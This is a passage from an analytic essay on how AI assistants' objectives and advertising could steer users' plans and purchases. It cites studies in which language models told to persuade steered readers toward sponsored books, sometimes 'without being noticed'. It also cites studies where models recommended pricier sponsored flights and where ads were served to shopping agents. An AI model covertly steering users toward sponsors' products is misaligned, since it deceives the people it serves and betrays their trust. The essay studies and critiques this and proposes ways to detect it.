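On X, people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and a plan can have much larger lasting effects. Suppose Hanna approves a plan to become a ward manager. She pays for a course, gives up her night shifts and tells her colleagues. A year later, she would value going back to her old path at 10 and carrying on at 8, but lost fees and awkward conversations would reduce the value of going back by 3, to 7. She therefore carries on, even if the company has since corrected the assistant's objective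 or she has stopped using it.

Drexler notes that people normally revise long-term strategies, so adopting one need not mean a long-term commitment. But revising a strategy doesn't recover the money already spent on it or undo other people's reliance on it. The commitment should be strongest for plans that are hard to reverse, and close to zero for a month with a free app. It isn't always bad, since many people pay for a course in advance so that they will go.

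To test this, researchers would assign people to assistants with different objectives, withdraw the assistants after six months, and give everyone the same independent adviser. If the groups' plans became alike within a few months, the prediction would be wrong. The researchers could also offer to pay a random half of each group's members the cost of leaving their existing commitments. If plans became alike only in that half, the cost of leaving had kept people from changing their plans. If plans stayed different in both halves, the groups might have come to want different things.

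### How planning differs from scrolling

These predictions hold only to the extent that people treat plans the way they treat videos in a feed. Hanna chose videos on the bus in a second or two, without ever telling the feed what she wanted. With the assistant, she states her goal, can think about the plans for a week, and will eventually find out whether she can talk to her mother-in-law. If she pays for the assistant, she can also cancel, although a company that depends on renewals loses revenue when a customer reaches her goal and no longer needs the assistant.

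People may also fail to adopt goals that a machine writes for them. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) had 470 people reflect on the past year. Some then wrote their own goals, while others received goals that a language model wrote from their reflections. The model's goals were more specific and measurable, but people felt less ownership of them (by 1.38 standard deviations) and less commitment to them (by 1.19). Two weeks later, 73 percent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 percent of those who received the model's goals.

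This is the best evidence against the idea that users readily adopt an assistant's ends as their own. It also counts against measuring success by approval, since someone can accept a well-written goal and then do nothing about it. However, Chi and colleagues gave people finished goals rather than a choice of drafts. Picking one of three drafts and changing a line might restore the feeling of ownership without giving the person much more say over what the drafts contain. A company that trained its assistant on follow-through would have a reason to look for such methods. The loss of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities, who, according to the researchers, are the most likely to ask AI for help.

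Other features of plans make the effect stronger. A year's plan contains dozens of decisions, and Hanna may approve it because she likes the first three. She can tell within a minute whether a video is dull, but it could take her months to discover that a plan was poor, and even then she wouldn't know how the omitted plan would have turned out. An assistant can also give reasons for its plan, such as why an app suits a nurse who works shifts, whereas a feed can only put the axe video first.

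### Sponsored books and sponsored flights

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how much the reasons matter. In its experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose one book to keep from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chat with one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people ignoring the promotion should have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

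| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

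The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged over everyone. A person who noticed nothing scores zero.

Position alone made little difference. Telling the model to argue for the sponsored books more than doubled the rate at which people chose them, and warning people in advance did not significantly reduce that rate. Users of the chat were also more satisfied than users of the search page, so a company that tracked satisfaction would have seen no sign of a problem.

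Afterwards, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the conditions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar to their book, so many may have hardly cared which book they got. Steering someone between two novels that she values at less than a dollar is much easier than steering her between two careers.

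The experiment also provides little evidence about what an assistant would learn to do by itself, because the researchers told the models to persuade. They did not vary which books were in the catalogue, so the experiment tests how reasons affect choices within a menu. It does not test the effect of leaving options off the menu, which was the concern in the earlier example with the three plans.

Users can protect themselves from some of this by asking the assistant to put the options in a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the company running the chat gently nudged them to. In the new tests, a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table puts the prices next to each other, which makes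 it hard to argue for the more expensive flight. It would not help users whose assistant had already dropped the cheaper flight, or users who didn't think to ask for one.

Telling people about an assistant's leanings can also make them more careful, though not necessarily better at spotting slanted advice. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an overview of an AI system's values accepted fewer of its writing suggestions, even though most suggestions were neutral with respect to those values.

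Agents that shop on a person's behalf remove even these protections. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that serve ads to the AI agents connected to them. An agent could read the ad, and perhaps its label, while the user saw only the proposed purchase.

### Who pays for the suggestions

Commercial assistants mostly keep advertising apart from their answers, according to the official company documents compared in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). ChatGPT may show labelled ads below its replies to users of the free and cheapest paid tiers, and Microsoft separates the ads in Copilot from the unpaid response. Google can place ads above, below or, in some markets, within the AI summaries in its search results. Anthropic shows no ads in Claude.

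OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that OpenAI has also ruled out optimising for engagement. The company picks ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her reactions to earlier ads. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* describes a test by 404 Media in which turning off personalisation didn't remove ads that matched the current conversation.

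If OpenAI keeps these promises, commission doesn't affect which plans Hanna sees. An ad for the language app might appear under a shortlist that recommends the class and the calls, and she would know that someone had paid for it.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from an assistant's answers reward it for taking up more of people's time and bringing them back more often, though the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with the companies it implicitly criticises, but events in 2026 lend the argument some support.

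When OpenAI introduced ads in February, it kept them away from conversations about health. By August, it was accepting some health and finance ads, and its rules had changed four times since March, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Financial services' share of American spending on ChatGPT ads grew from 2 to 13 percent between April and September, according to Sensor Tower figures in Medianews' *Reklama w ChatGPT daje sklepom w USA o 64 proc. mniej przychodu*. Someone who asks an assistant to plan her savings may now see ads that concern the same decision.

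Google has moved in the same direction. In March, it showed no ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to people who had connected their personal apps. It has since begun testing ads for these users, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*. In late October, it also introduced ads in answers to follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google says people click on sponsored and unpaid product listings in AI Mode at similar rates, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. This could mean that the ads are useful or that people pay little attention to the labels.

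Ads kept separate from an assistant's answers may not earn enough. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* summarises a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who found that in the US, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought online shops $0.89 in revenue, while a visit from a Google search ad brought $2.45. The exact gap is uncertain because a single advertiser accounted for two thirds of the purchases made through ChatGPT ads. Kaiser and Schulze told Kommersant, in *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, that OpenAI could earn more by integrating ads more closely into its answers, but might lose users' trust. The results of Salvi and colleagues suggest that closer integration could earn more, and that many users might not notice it.

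The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust an assistant's answers if a company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. Labeling ads would not settle this, because such training could make the answers themselves favor sponsors' products. Outsiders could check by asking the same model for the same plans many times before and after a firm starts to advertise, then comparing the change in how often its products appear with the change for similar firms that don't advertise. If the advertiser's products became more frequent relative to the others, OpenAI's promise would be false. If they didn't, the plans could still favor whatever keeps people subscribed, and finding that out would take the longer experiments with declared goals.
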